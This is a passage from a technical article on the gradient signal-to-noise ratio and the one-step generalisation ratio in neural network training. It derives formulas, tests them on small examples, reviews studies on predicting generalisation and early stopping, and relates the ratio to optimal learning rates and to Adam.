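fall in test loss = η Σ ḡⱼ · ḡ′ⱼ

Both averages estimate the same true mean, mⱼ, and each has its own sampling error:

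ḡⱼ = mⱼ + eⱼ and ḡ′ⱼ = mⱼ + e′ⱼ

The errors are zero on average, the variance of eⱼ is ρⱼ²/n, and the two errors are independent because the sets share no examples. The average of ḡⱼ² is therefore mⱼ² + ρⱼ²/n, while the average of ḡⱼ · ḡ′ⱼ is only mⱼ². Adding up the parameters gives

expected fall in training loss = η Σ (mⱼ² + ρⱼ²/n)

expected fall in test loss = η Σ mⱼ²

The training loss falls further than the loss on new examples because the same training examples are used to choose the direction of the step and to measure its effect. Part of the fall comes from fitting the sampling error in those examples, which new examples do not share.

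For instance, if a data point's gradient is equally likely to be 3, −1, 2 or −2, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 4.25. With 17 training examples, the expected fall in training loss is η(0.25 + 4.25/17) = 0.5η and the expected fall in test loss is 0.25η, so the OSGR is 0.5.

Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, say that the result assumes both sets are large. But the expected falls do not depend on the size of the test set. A large test set only brings a single measurement closer to the expectation.

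The same two expressions, with |G|² for the sum of squared means and tr(Σ) for the sum of variances, appear in Roberts (2021), *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, a paper first presented at a 2018 workshop. Roberts also treats the case in which the update and the measured loss use different but overlapping sets of examples. The expected fall is then η times

|G|² + tr(Σ) · (number of shared examples) / (product of the two set sizes)

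If the update uses a minibatch of B examples from a training set of n, and the loss covers the whole training set, the fraction is B/(nB) = 1/n. So to first order, the OSGR measured on the whole training set is the same for a minibatch update of any size as for a full-batch update.

### The formula with weights

Liu and colleagues write the result as

OSGR = 1 − (1/n) Σ Wⱼ / (rⱼ + 1/n)

The weight Wⱼ is the share of the expected fall in training loss that comes from changing parameter j:

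Wⱼ = (mⱼ² + ρⱼ²/n) / Σₖ (mₖ² + ρₖ²/n)

The weights add up to 1. The fraction of the fall in training loss from parameter j that does not carry over to test data is (ρⱼ²/n) / (mⱼ² + ρⱼ²/n), or (1/n) / (rⱼ + 1/n) after dividing top and bottom by ρⱼ². The formula subtracts the weighted average of these fractions over the parameters from 1.

If every parameter has the same GSNR, r, the weights no longer matter and

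OSGR = nr / (1 + nr)

| GSNR of every parameter | OSGR, n = 1,000 | OSGR, n = 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.9998 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The OSGR depends on the product nr, so halving the GSNR lowers the OSGR as much as halving the training set does. Once nr is well above 1, raising the GSNR further hardly changes the OSGR. When n is large, the OSGR can be close to 1 even if the GSNR is far too small to detect in a single minibatch.

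### Only the pooled ratio counts

In the formula, each parameter's GSNR seems to contribute separately, but most of this detail cancels. The second factor in each term, 1/(rⱼ + 1/n), equals ρⱼ² / (mⱼ² + ρⱼ²/n), and its denominator is the numerator of Wⱼ. Multiplying the two leaves

Wⱼ / (rⱼ + 1/n) = ρⱼ² / Σₖ (mₖ² + ρₖ²/n)

The sum over j contains only the total variance and the total squared mean. With s for the pooled ratio, Σ mⱼ² / Σ ρⱼ²,

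OSGR = ns / (1 + ns) = n / (n + noise scale)

Under plain gradient descent, a network's OSGR therefore depends only on its gradient noise scale and the number of training examples. When the two are equal, the OSGR is 0.5.

The average GSNR does not determine the OSGR. Suppose the earlier two-parameter network, with an average GSNR of 50.5, is trained on 100 examples. Its pooled ratio is 1 and its OSGR is 0.99. If the mean gradient of parameter 1 shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the average GSNR falls only to 50.0, because parameter 2's much larger GSNR dominates it, but the pooled ratio drops to 0.01 and the OSGR to 0.50. The average GSNR and the OSGR can also move in opposite directions. In the example where the average GSNR doubled between early and late training while the pooled ratio fell to a hundredth of its early value, the OSGR for 100 examples falls from 0.99 to 0.50.

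A weaker version of the per-parameter reading is still true. The pooled ratio is an average of the GSNRs weighted by variance, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. If every parameter has a GSNR of at least 0.01, then with 1,000 examples the OSGR is at least about 0.91. Raising one parameter's GSNR by enlarging its mean gradient, with all the variances unchanged, also raises the OSGR. But a higher average GSNR in one network than in another, or at one point in a run than at another, does not guarantee a higher OSGR.

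Later papers mostly cite the per-parameter form. Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*, give the pooled form and then the weighted form, and conclude from the weighted form that a high GSNR goes with strong generalisation. Du and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues as showing in theory that a large GSNR helps deep networks generalise. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* describes parameters with a higher GSNR as contributing more to generalisation. Parameter 2 in the two-parameter network is a counterexample under plain gradient descent, because it has a GSNR of 100 but contributes almost nothing. The GSNRs of individual parameters matter once parameters have different step sizes, because the cancellation then fails.

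The pooled form gives a rough estimate of the OSGR from published noise scales. McCandlish and colleagues found an average noise scale of about 2,000 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which gives an OSGR of 50,000/52,000, or 0.96. Late in Aach and colleagues' runs, the noise scale reached tens of thousands of images, and a value of 25,000 would give 0.67. Their language models had a noise scale of about 1 million tokens after training on 20 billion tokens, which gives 0.99995 if tokens count as independent examples. By this calculation, the OSGR of an image classifier falls during training, even if its average GSNR rises as it did for Liu and colleagues. The calculation assumes that training gradients behave like gradients on new data, which becomes doubtful as a network fits its training set.

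### Steps that are not small

The derivation drops every term that contains η², and these terms matter at ordinary learning rates. In the rent model, the first-order expression predicts that an update with η = 0.01 lowers the training loss by 10.05, but the loss falls by 8.18. With η = 0.1, it predicts a fall of 100.5, but the update raises the loss.

A model with one parameter gives the exact effect on the OSGR. Suppose some quantity y has mean μ and variance s², and the model predicts the same number, w, for every example, with a loss of ½(w − y)². The per-example gradient is w − y. Its mean is d = w − μ and its variance is s², so the GSNR is d²/s². If R is the OSGR for very small steps, the exact value for a step of size η is

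(R − η/2) / (1 − η/2)

For R = 0.5, the OSGR is 0.47 at η = 0.1, 0.33 at η = 0.5 and 0 at η = 1. A step with η = 1 moves w straight to the average of the training examples. When R = 0.5, that average is typically as far from μ as the starting point, so the test loss does not improve. In this model the small-step formula always overstates the OSGR, and the error grows with the learning rate.

### Data the network has already fitted

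The derivation also requires the training and test gradients to have the same distribution. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the "non-overfitting limit approximation" in *Accelerating Large Batch Training via Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio (GSNR)*. It holds when the parameters don't depend on the training examples, as at a random starting point, but is no longer exactly true after the first update, which uses those examples.

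In the one-parameter model, suppose the true mean is 0, the training examples average 0.1, and w starts at −1. Gradient descent moves w up towards 0.1. Until w reaches 0, each small step lowers both the training loss and the test loss. Between 0 and 0.1, each step lowers the training loss but raises the test loss, so the measured ratio is negative. The formula contains only squares and variances, so it cannot give a negative value and cannot represent ordinary overfitting, in which the test loss rises while the training loss falls.

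The failure does not depend on this particular sample. With s = 1, 100 training examples, a starting distance of 1 from the true mean and η = 0.1, the expected test loss starts to rise after 44 steps. The exact expected gap after t steps is

(s²/n) · (1 − (1 − η)ᵗ)

Adding up the one-step formula over the same steps gives ηt · s²/n, which equals the true gap after one step but is ten times the true gap after 100. The formula treats each update as if it used a fresh training set with new sampling error. The run reuses one training set, so the error is the same at every step, and the gap stops growing once w has fitted it.

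Roberts notes that training and test gradients diverge quickly as a model overfits, and adds a second term to the growth of the gap. For one update the growth becomes

η · tr(Σ_train)/n + η · G_train · (G_train − G_test)

G_train and G_test are the mean gradients on the training and test data, and the product between them is a dot product. (The paper prints the difference in brackets the other way round, which conflicts with its own formula for a single update.) The second term is positive when the training gradient is longer than the projection of the test gradient onto it, which can happen when the two point in different directions. This term can't be calculated from the training set alone because it depends on G_test.

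Minibatch training delays the problem. During the first epoch each minibatch is new to the network, so its gradient is a fair sample of the gradient on unseen data. This stops being true in the second epoch, when the examples repeat. Litman and Guo, whose rule for updating individual parameters starts from a similar one-step calculation, note that repeated epochs break their assumption that the current minibatch is independent of the optimiser's history. The premise is therefore most believable when training passes once through a large data set, where the formula already predicts an OSGR near 1, and least believable when a network sees a small data set hundreds of times, where the generalisation gap is usually a larger concern.

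### From one update to a whole run

A generalisation gap builds up over many updates, and the OSGR of each update can contribute to it in a simple way. At each step the gap grows by the fall in training loss minus the fall in test loss, which is (1 − OSGR) times the fall in training loss. If the OSGR here is the true ratio for each step, not the value from the formula, adding up the steps gives

final gap − starting gap = Σ (1 − OSGRₜ) · (fall in training loss at step t)

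A ten-class classifier that starts by giving every class the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30 on both training and test data. Suppose its training loss then falls to zero. If its OSGR, weighted by the fall in training loss at each step, averages 0.9, its test loss ends at 0.23. If the average is 0.5, its test loss ends at 1.15. Two networks that start and finish at the same training loss can therefore be compared by their average OSGRs, as long as the averages cover the whole run and use this weighting.

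A single step gives much less information. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and at one step |G|² is 100 and tr(Σ) is 10,000. The OSGR is 0.91 and the gap grows by 10η. At a later step |G|² is 0.1 and tr(Σ) is 100, so the OSGR is 0.5 and the gap grows by 0.1η. The gap grows a hundred times faster at the earlier step, despite its higher OSGR, because that step also lowers the training loss much more.

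Forouzesh and Thiran use the gradient noise without dividing it by the signal. For two minibatches, they define a penalty as the loss on the second after an update on the first, minus the loss on the second after an update on the second itself. Swapping the minibatches gives another penalty. To first order, the two penalties add up to η times the squared distance between the minibatch gradients, and this sum averages 2η · tr(Σ)/B. Their bound on the expected penalties depends mainly on the distance, which they call gradient disparity. In the example above, gradient disparity would be larger at the first moment, when the gap grows faster, although the OSGR is also higher there.

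Jiang and colleagues extend the one-step result by summing the growth of the gap over all the steps of a run. They reject the assumption of constant gradient variance as unrealistic, but they keep the assumption that training and test gradients have the same distribution, which made the sum ten times too large in the one-parameter model. They also use the variance of the minibatch gradient, so each step contributes η · tr(Σ)/B, whereas Roberts's calculation for the whole training set gives η · tr(Σ)/n. The larger amount is the gap between the minibatch just used and new data, not the usual generalisation gap.

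Another approach is to prove an upper bound on the generalisation gap for a whole run. *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators* (2023) adds up one term per step to bound the capacity of the functions that a run can reach. Each term is the maximum length of the step times the root-mean-square length of the per-example gradients, divided by √n. The root-mean-square length increases with both the mean and the variance of the gradients, so a stronger signal makes the bound larger. Every term is positive, so the bound also grows with each step. Forouzesh and Thiran point out that cumulative bounds of this kind are not meant for deciding when to stop training.

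### What happens at a minimum

Near the end of training, the training gradient shrinks towards zero, but its sampling error does not. For a single parameter, replacing m² with its unbiased estimate, ḡ² − ρ²/n, gives an estimated OSGR of 1 − 1/t², where t is the t-statistic. This estimate reaches zero at t² = 1. Cockpit's early-stopping rule, proposed in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017), stops a one-parameter model at the same point.

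At the minimum, the training gradient is zero, so no update takes place, neither loss falls, and the OSGR is zero divided by zero. A GSNR calculated from the training set is also zero, as it was for the rent model at the best-fitting line. This happens to every network that reaches a minimum where the gradients of individual examples still differ, whether it generalises well or badly.

The gap at the minimum can be any size. In the one-parameter model, it approaches s²/n, so doubling the variance of y doubles the gap while the final GSNR stays at zero. In the rent model, the training loss at the best line is 0.083. The average test loss is 0.160 when the line is fitted to five of the flats and tested on the sixth, for each flat in turn.

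Classical statistics has a formula for this case. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, apply the Takeuchi information criterion, from 1976, which estimates the gap at a minimum as

gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹C) / n

C is the matrix of average products of each pair of gradient entries, and at a minimum of the loss it equals the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures its curvature. In the one-parameter model, H is 1 and C is s², so the formula gives the exact answer, s²/n. The formula is meant for many examples, and its estimate for the rent model, 0.044, is too low but of the right order of magnitude.

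This formula compares gradient variance with curvature, whereas the OSGR compares it with the mean gradient. If H is diagonal, the estimated gap is the sum over parameters of ρⱼ²/(n · hⱼ), where hⱼ is the curvature for parameter j. Noise adds more to the gap where the loss is flat, because the same sampling error in the gradient moves the minimum further. Thomas and colleagues argue that curvature alone cannot predict the gap, because it does not measure how much the data vary between samples.

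Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four data sets and compared approximations of this criterion with the measured generalisation gap. The two correlated well in networks close to the regime where the tangent kernel hardly changes during training, but the correlation disappeared outside that regime. Their theory predicts this, because the criterion assumes a unique minimum, and networks that learn features have many equivalent ones. The classical formula for the final gap is therefore also likely to be unreliable for a network whose GSNR rises because its features improve.

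## Does the ratio predict generalisation?

Liu and colleagues tested their formula by calculating the OSGR in two ways in real training runs, once from the recorded training and test losses and once from the training gradients, using the formula. If the formula is right, plotting one against the other should put the points on the diagonal.

### Measured and calculated OSGR

On MNIST, they used a small convolutional network, full-batch gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.001. For each setting, they drew ten training sets, trained a copy of the same starting network on each, and averaged the results. They ran similar experiments with a deeper network on CIFAR-10 and with a tiny network trained on noisy examples of y = x₀·x₁.

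| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Product of two inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 1,000 to 15,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 | 50 to 6,000 |
| Noise in the targets | Up to 50% of labels randomised | Up to 40% of labels randomised | Random errors of up to ±0.2 to ±8 |
| Network widths tried | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Combinations of settings | 280 | 105 | 280 |
| Early in training | Close to the diagonal | Off the diagonal, strong correlation | Close to the diagonal |
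| Late in training | Scattered, correlation still high | Strong correlation until training begins to converge | Calculated side falls sharply |

Liu and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation causes the early mismatch on CIFAR-10. Its running averages change during training and affect the test loss, but gradient descent doesn't update them and the formula has no term for them.

The late mismatch arises because the calculated side is estimated from the training gradient, which shrinks near a minimum while its variance does not, so the estimate can fall to zero or below. This probably explains the steep drop in the third task.

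The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A correlation coefficient measures how close the points are to some straight line, which need not be the line where calculated and measured values are equal. Calculated values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate perfectly with measured values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The settings also differ in the number of examples and the amount of label noise, both of which strongly affect how well any network generalises. The number of examples also appears in the formula, so a good part of the correlation may come from comparing runs on 1,000 images with runs on 15,000.

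The learning rate is so small that the first-order expressions for the two losses are nearly exact, so the experiment mainly tests the assumption that training and test gradients have the same distribution. The early agreement supports this assumption for networks that have hardly fitted their data, and the late scatter shows that it fails later in training. Both plotted quantities are computed only from sums over all parameters, so the experiment supports the pooled ratio but does not test the average GSNR, which is the quantity that separated real from random labels in their CIFAR runs.

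### Forecasting a run from its first epochs

Naik and colleagues tried to predict a network's final test accuracy from its first few epochs of training, using a program that combines many small decision trees. They trained 23,788 networks for up to 15 epochs. They used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, and trained each on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The runs differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether they used batch normalisation. They sampled these settings in two rounds, and about half the runs in the second round had settings close to the boundary between success and failure.

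With five epochs of records and the four settings, the forecasts had an R² (the share of variation in final accuracy they accounted for) of 0.92 to 0.99 on held-out runs. Naik and colleagues also compared two forecasts made without the settings, to see what the internal signals contribute. The first used only the curves of training loss and training accuracy. The second also used the ratio of mean to standard deviation across minibatches and the growth in the length of the weight vector.

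| Data and network | Gain in R² from the two signals | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.060 | 0.052 to 0.069 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.033 | 0.027 to 0.039 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.010 | 0.008 to 0.012 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.040 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 0.012 | 0.004 to 0.019 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.007 |

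The gain is reliable in all six cases but small in most of them. In the best case, the two signals cut the forecast's average error by 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. An engineer knows the four settings before training starts, and adding those to the curves instead cut the error by about 3.5 points, from 7.5 to 4.0.

Because Naik and colleagues added the two signals together, the table does not show how much the gradient ratio contributes alone. In a separate analysis of the full forecast for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the forecast got. Shuffling the change in training accuracy worsened it the most by far. Weight growth and the latest gradient ratio had the next largest effects, ahead of most of the loss features.

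Some of the gain may also arise because the ratio reflects the training settings. The ratio here is for minibatch gradients, so it depends on the batch size. For a parameter with a GSNR of 0.001, the mean is about 0.18 standard deviations for batches of 32 and 0.51 for batches of 256. The ratio can therefore partly stand in for the batch size in a forecast that doesn't include it.

Naik and colleagues predicted test accuracy, not the generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10, a network that learns nothing gets 10% on both the training and test images, so it has poor accuracy but no gap. The gradient ratio was most useful for identifying runs roughly like this. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it separated the worst quarter of runs from the rest almost immediately, but distinguished the other three quarters from one another much less clearly. So it looks useful as an early warning of a failing run, but there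 is little evidence here that it can be used to choose between two good ones.

### Silencing the most consistent parameters

Michalkiewicz and colleagues used the ratio to change training, not to predict its outcome. They worked on domain generalisation, in which a network trains on, say, photographs, paintings and cartoons and must then classify sketches. They wanted to raise the network's GSNR but could not optimise it directly. Instead, they switched off the parameters with the highest GSNR at each step. This is meant to make the rest of the network learn from less obvious patterns, which may carry over better to a new domain.

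Each update takes two passes through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The first pass computes the gradients for a batch of 128 images and uses them to estimate each parameter's GSNR. The method then sets small square patches of activations to zero, choosing their positions by GSNR with some randomness. The second pass computes the gradients that the optimiser uses. The method also learns how much to zero in each block of layers, by testing whether an update on some of the images helps on other, dissimilar images.

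On PACS, a benchmark with photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, the full method averaged 85.84% accuracy on the domain left out of training. Ordinary training on the other three domains gave 79.68%, and RSC, an earlier method that switches off the features with the largest gradients, gave 83.90%. The new method beat RSC by about two points on two larger benchmarks, although two other methods did slightly better than the new method on one of them.

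A more informative comparison keeps the way of dropping activations the same and changes only the rule for choosing them. These are average accuracies on PACS:

| Way of dropping | Random choice | Largest gradients | Highest GSNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout | 79.88% | 83.01% | 83.96% |
| DropBlock | 79.2% | 83.15% | 84.43% |
| SpatialDropout | 80.65% | 83.22% | 83.31% |
| RSC | 81.73% | 83.90% | 84.38% |

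Choosing by gradient size gains 2.2 to 4.0 points over a random choice, and choosing by GSNR adds another 0.1 to 1.3. Michalkiewicz and colleagues call the advantage of GSNR significant, but most of the improvement over a random choice comes from gradient size alone. The table doesn't report the spread between repeated runs, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

There is some doubt about which quantity the paper used. Its printed formula for the ratio divides the mean by the variance without squaring the mean. If the code does the same, a parameter with a negative mean gradient can never rank high, and parameters with small gradients tend to rank higher, since halving all of a parameter's gradients doubles its score. The printed rule for the mask also keeps the parameters with the highest scores, which is the opposite of what the text describes. These may be mistakes only in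 the paper and not in the code.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues also plotted the average GSNR during training. It was higher with their method than without it until convergence, when the two were almost equal. This fits the claim that a higher ratio helps but doesn't establish it, because their method also forces the network to use different features, which could improve accuracy on new domains regardless of the GSNR. The OSGR formula gives the claim little support here, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same source.

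### Gradient variance as a rival

The variance of the gradient alone may predict the generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Yiding Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on the same 2,187 networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three options for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped each network when its training loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise a network could have a small gap just from fitting its data less closely.

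Their main score, Ψ, is based on how often a measure and the generalisation gap put two networks in the same order when the networks differ in only one setting. It runs from −1 to 1, and a measure that orders 65% of pairs correctly scores 0.30. Gradient variance at the end of training scored 0.292, with lower variance going with a smaller gap, and the correlation was positive for each of the seven settings. Gradient variance after the first epoch scored only 0.098, and it ordered most pairs of networks that differed in depth the wrong way round.

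Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*) repeated this kind of comparison with three convolutional architectures, measuring the gap on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on artificially corrupted versions of them. The table gives Ψ for the relevant measures. Sharpness is how much the loss rises after a small change to the weights, though the two studies define it differently.

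| Measure | Jiang and colleagues, clean images | Nakai and colleagues, clean images | Nakai and colleagues, corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient variance at the end | 0.292 | −0.014 | 0.175 |
| Variance / squared mean, averaged over parameters | | 0.039 | −0.038 |
| Gradient noise relative to curvature | | −0.008 | 0.156 |
| Sharpness | 0.398 | 0.125 | 0.190 |
| Training loss | 0.147 | −0.096 | 0.077 |

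On clean images, the gradient variance lost all its predictive value in the second study, probably because Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs instead of stopping at a fixed training loss. Strong weight decay then leaves a network with a higher training loss, larger and more variable gradients, and a smaller generalisation gap. This would explain why the variance scored −0.23 when only the weight decay changed but 0.29 when only the learning rate changed. In the networks of Jiang and colleagues, both scores were about 0.43. The final gradient variance therefore partly measures how closely a network has fitted its training set, so it is a fair predictor only when the networks have fitted their data equally well.

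The measure in the second row of the table comes closest here to testing the GSNR across many finished networks, and it scores close to zero for both kinds of image. Nakai and colleagues call it the gradient noise scale, but it differs from the noise scale of McCandlish and colleagues. It is the average over parameters of the inverse ratio for minibatch gradients, so parameters with a mean gradient near zero dominate it. If four parameters have ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 0.0001, their inverses average about 2,500, almost entirely because of the last one. The average's poor score therefore does not show that the pooled ratio would predict generalisation poorly.

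The third row is the Takeuchi criterion, which Thomas and colleagues recommend over curvature alone. It scored about zero on clean images. Nakai and colleagues used a rough version that ignores interactions between parameters, which may have lowered its score. The low score also agrees with Naganuma and colleagues' finding that the criterion stops tracking the generalisation gap once a network's features change a lot during training.

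These measures should also be compared with an ordinary validation set. Nakai and colleagues used each measure to try to pick, from a group of networks, the one with the smallest gap on corrupted images. On a scale from 0 for the best network in the group to 1 for the worst, the best sharpness measure averaged 0.132, accuracy on ordinary held-out images 0.178, and a random choice 0.394. The uncertainty intervals of the first two overlap.

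### Deciding when to stop

Gradient statistics can also help decide when to stop a single training run. This is easier than ranking different networks, because the architecture and settings stay the same.

Forouzesh and Thiran compared gradient disparity, the distance between the gradients of two minibatches, with k-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the data into k parts, trains on all but one and measures the loss on the remaining part. The patience of a stopping rule is the number of warning signs allowed before training ends. The table shows one of their comparisons, on a task where an untrained network gets about 1% of examples right.

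| Patience | Cross-validation: epoch, test accuracy | Gradient disparity: epoch, test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0.98% | 17, 7.36% |
| 5 | 14, 6.79% | 24, 9.99% |
| 10 | 24, 7.58% | 29, 10.41% |

Gradient disparity gave better accuracy than cross-validation at every patience from 1 to 10. At a patience of 1, part of its advantage came from cross-validation stopping training after one epoch, before the network had learned anything. Cross-validation also withholds some examples from training, which hurts most when data are scarce. Accuracy was very low under both rules, so the task is difficult and may not represent ordinary training.

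The rule in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* is closer to the GSNR. It stops training when the average of t² over all parameters falls below about 1. It adds little computation and lets the optimiser train on all the data. The paper tests the rule on least-squares fitting, logistic regression and a fully connected network. These tests show that the idea works but provide little evidence about large networks.

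The paper also has preliminary results for a version that stops training each parameter separately. A single minibatch is a poor basis for deciding when to stop. A parameter with no signal has a t² below 1 in about 68% of minibatches, so the rule would keep training it about a third of the time. A parameter whose true GSNR is one divided by the batch size, where the signal in the minibatch gradient equals the noise, would have a t² below 1 in 48% of minibatches. Averaging over many parameters or many minibatches makes the decision much more reliable.

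### Correlation and cause

A setting such as the learning rate can change both the gradient statistics and the generalisation gap, so the two will move together across runs even if neither affects the other. Jiang and colleagues show how this can mislead. Over all their networks, a measure that identifies a network's depth and is otherwise random would have a plain rank correlation of 0.362 with the generalisation gap, higher than the 0.311 for the final gradient variance. On Ψ, which compares networks that differ in one setting at a time, the depth measure drops to 0.11, while the gradient variance scores 0.292.

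Ψ does not remove the problem, because the one setting that changes can still affect both quantities. Jiang and colleagues therefore also estimated how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger gap when the values of up to two settings are already known. They scored this from 0 to 1 and took the lowest value over all choices of settings. The final gradient variance scored 0.033, the variance after one epoch 0.001 and the best sharpness measure 0.054. For comparison, the true gap with a little random noise added scored 0.164. The final variance therefore gives a little information beyond the settings. The test assumes that settings influence generalisation only through some measure of this kind, and it leaves the other five settings free to vary.

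The timing of the measurement is also a problem. Most of the generalisation gap has already opened by the time the training loss is 0.01, so the gradient variance at that point cannot have caused it and at best reflects the conditions that did. Variance early in training could in principle be a cause, but the variance after one epoch was a poor predictor.

Better evidence would come from changing the ratio while holding everything else fixed, but it is hard to see how to do this. A larger batch raises the ratio of the minibatch gradient but not the ratio of the individual examples' gradients. Switching off parameters changes which features the network learns. Jiang and colleagues also point out that adding a measure to the loss can make optimisation harder or duplicate regularisation that the optimiser already provides, so a failure to improve generalisation this way would not settle the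 question either.

Liu and colleagues compared the two sides of the formula only at individual points in training. A more direct test would add up the growth in the generalisation gap that the formula predicts at each step of a run and compare the total with the actual gap. The predicted total would probably be too large for networks that see the same data many times, as it was in the one-parameter model.

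### Language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Naik and colleagues did not study language models, and Nakai and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for transformers. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives some support to that warning. It compares several measures with the generalisation gap for GPT-2, trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and optimisers. Sharpness, which had done best in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, was unreliable, and with AdamW, sharper solutions tended to have smaller gaps. A measure of the set of weights that training settles into did better. The study does not test the GSNR, but if the ranking by sharpness can reverse between image classifiers and language models, results for gradient variance may not carry over either.

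Large language models also have a smaller generalisation gap for the ratio to predict. The OSGR calculated for Aach and colleagues' language models was so close to 1 that even a large error in the measured noise scale would hardly change the predicted gap. The ratio is more likely to matter in fine-tuning, where a model often trains repeatedly on a small data set.

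## Learning rate: step sizes that depend on the ratio

The GSNR is more directly useful for setting the size of each parameter update than for predicting generalisation, because a parameter should take a shorter step when its gradient is noisy than when it is exact.

### The best step for one parameter

Suppose that near the current value of a parameter the loss is quadratic, with slope m and curvature h. Moving the parameter by δ changes the loss by mδ + ½hδ². SGD moves it by −ηg, where g is the minibatch gradient. The average of g is m and the average of g² is m² + ρ²/B, so the expected change in the loss is

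−ηm² + ½hη²(m² + ρ²/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the loss from overshooting. Noise appears only in the second term, which grows with the square of the step. The expected loss is lowest when

η = (1/h) · Br / (1 + Br)

With an exact gradient, the best learning rate is 1/h, which takes the parameter to the minimum in one step. With a noisy gradient, the best learning rate is 1/h multiplied by Br/(1 + Br), where B is the batch size and r is the GSNR. For a GSNR of 0.01, this factor is 0.09 with a batch of 10, 0.5 with a batch of 100 and 0.91 with a batch of 1,000. When Br is well below 1, the factor is close to Br, so the best learning rate grows roughly in proportion to the batch size.

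The same factor gives the expected fall in the loss as a fraction of the fall from an exact gradient. Any step more than twice the best length raises the loss on average. With a GSNR of 0.01 and a batch of 10, a full step of 1/h raises the expected loss nine times as much as the same step with the exact gradient would lower it.

The GSNR usually falls as a parameter approaches its best value, so the formula also shrinks the learning rate over time. Take the one-parameter model that predicts the same number, w, for every example, where h is 1. Suppose w starts very far from the true mean, SGD sees one new example per step, and m² is the average squared error over possible samples. The best learning rates are then 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which make w the average of the examples so far. That average is the best possible estimate of the true mean from those examples. With many parameters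 the result is weaker, because the formula minimises the loss after the next update only, and a sequence of such steps need not be the best over a whole run.

### Estimating the step during training

Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2012), in *No More Pesky Learning Rates*, derived this formula for batches of one example, where the factor is r/(1 + r). They assumed that every example has a quadratic loss with the same curvature but its own ideal parameter values, and that the parameters do not interact. Their optimiser, vSGD, estimates the quantities in the formula during training by keeping running averages of each parameter's gradient, squared gradient and curvature. It sets each parameter's learning rate to the square of the average gradient, divided by the product of the average squared gradient and the average curvature. Estimating the curvature takes a second backward pass, which roughly doubles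 the computation.

The length of the running averages also adapts. The memory grows by almost one example per step when the estimated ratio is small, and shrinks to almost nothing when the ratio is close to 1, because old gradients are less relevant after a parameter has made a large move. A longer memory also reduces the upward bias in the square of the average gradient. With a memory of 100 examples, a parameter with no signal would still have an estimated factor of about 0.005. Early estimates are the least reliable, so vSGD initially multiplies the average squared gradient by a tenth of the number of parameters, which keeps the first steps tiny.

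In one artificial test, the best value of a parameter jumped every 300 steps. vSGD's learning rate decayed between jumps and rose again soon after each one, which no fixed decay schedule can do. When the best value stayed fixed, a learning rate of 1/t at step t did better than vSGD, but 0.2/t did far worse. On standard tasks such as digit recognition, Schaul and colleagues report that untuned vSGD matched SGD with the best settings from a systematic search.

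They also derive a version with one learning rate for the whole network. If h⁺ is the largest curvature of any parameter, the best shared rate is at least

(1/h⁺) · |G|² / (|G|² + tr(Σ))

The second factor, coherence, depends only on the pooled ratio. So with a shared learning rate, the pooled ratio again replaces the GSNRs of individual parameters.

### Adam as a ratio

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, and Kingma and Ba themselves called this quotient a signal-to-noise ratio. If the averages were exact, the first would be m and the second m² + ρ²/B, and the length of Adam's step would be

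η · √(Br / (1 + Br))

Adam's step is the learning rate η times the square root of the factor in the best-step formula. It doesn't depend on the curvature or the size of the gradient, so it is never longer than η, and its direction depends only on the sign of the gradient. In the earlier two-parameter network, parameter 1 has a GSNR of 1 and parameter 2 has a GSNR of 100. The mean gradient of parameter 2 is a thousand times smaller. With a batch size of one, plain gradient descent moves parameter 2 a thousandth as far as parameter 1, while Adam moves parameter 1 by 0.71η and parameter 2 by 0.995η.

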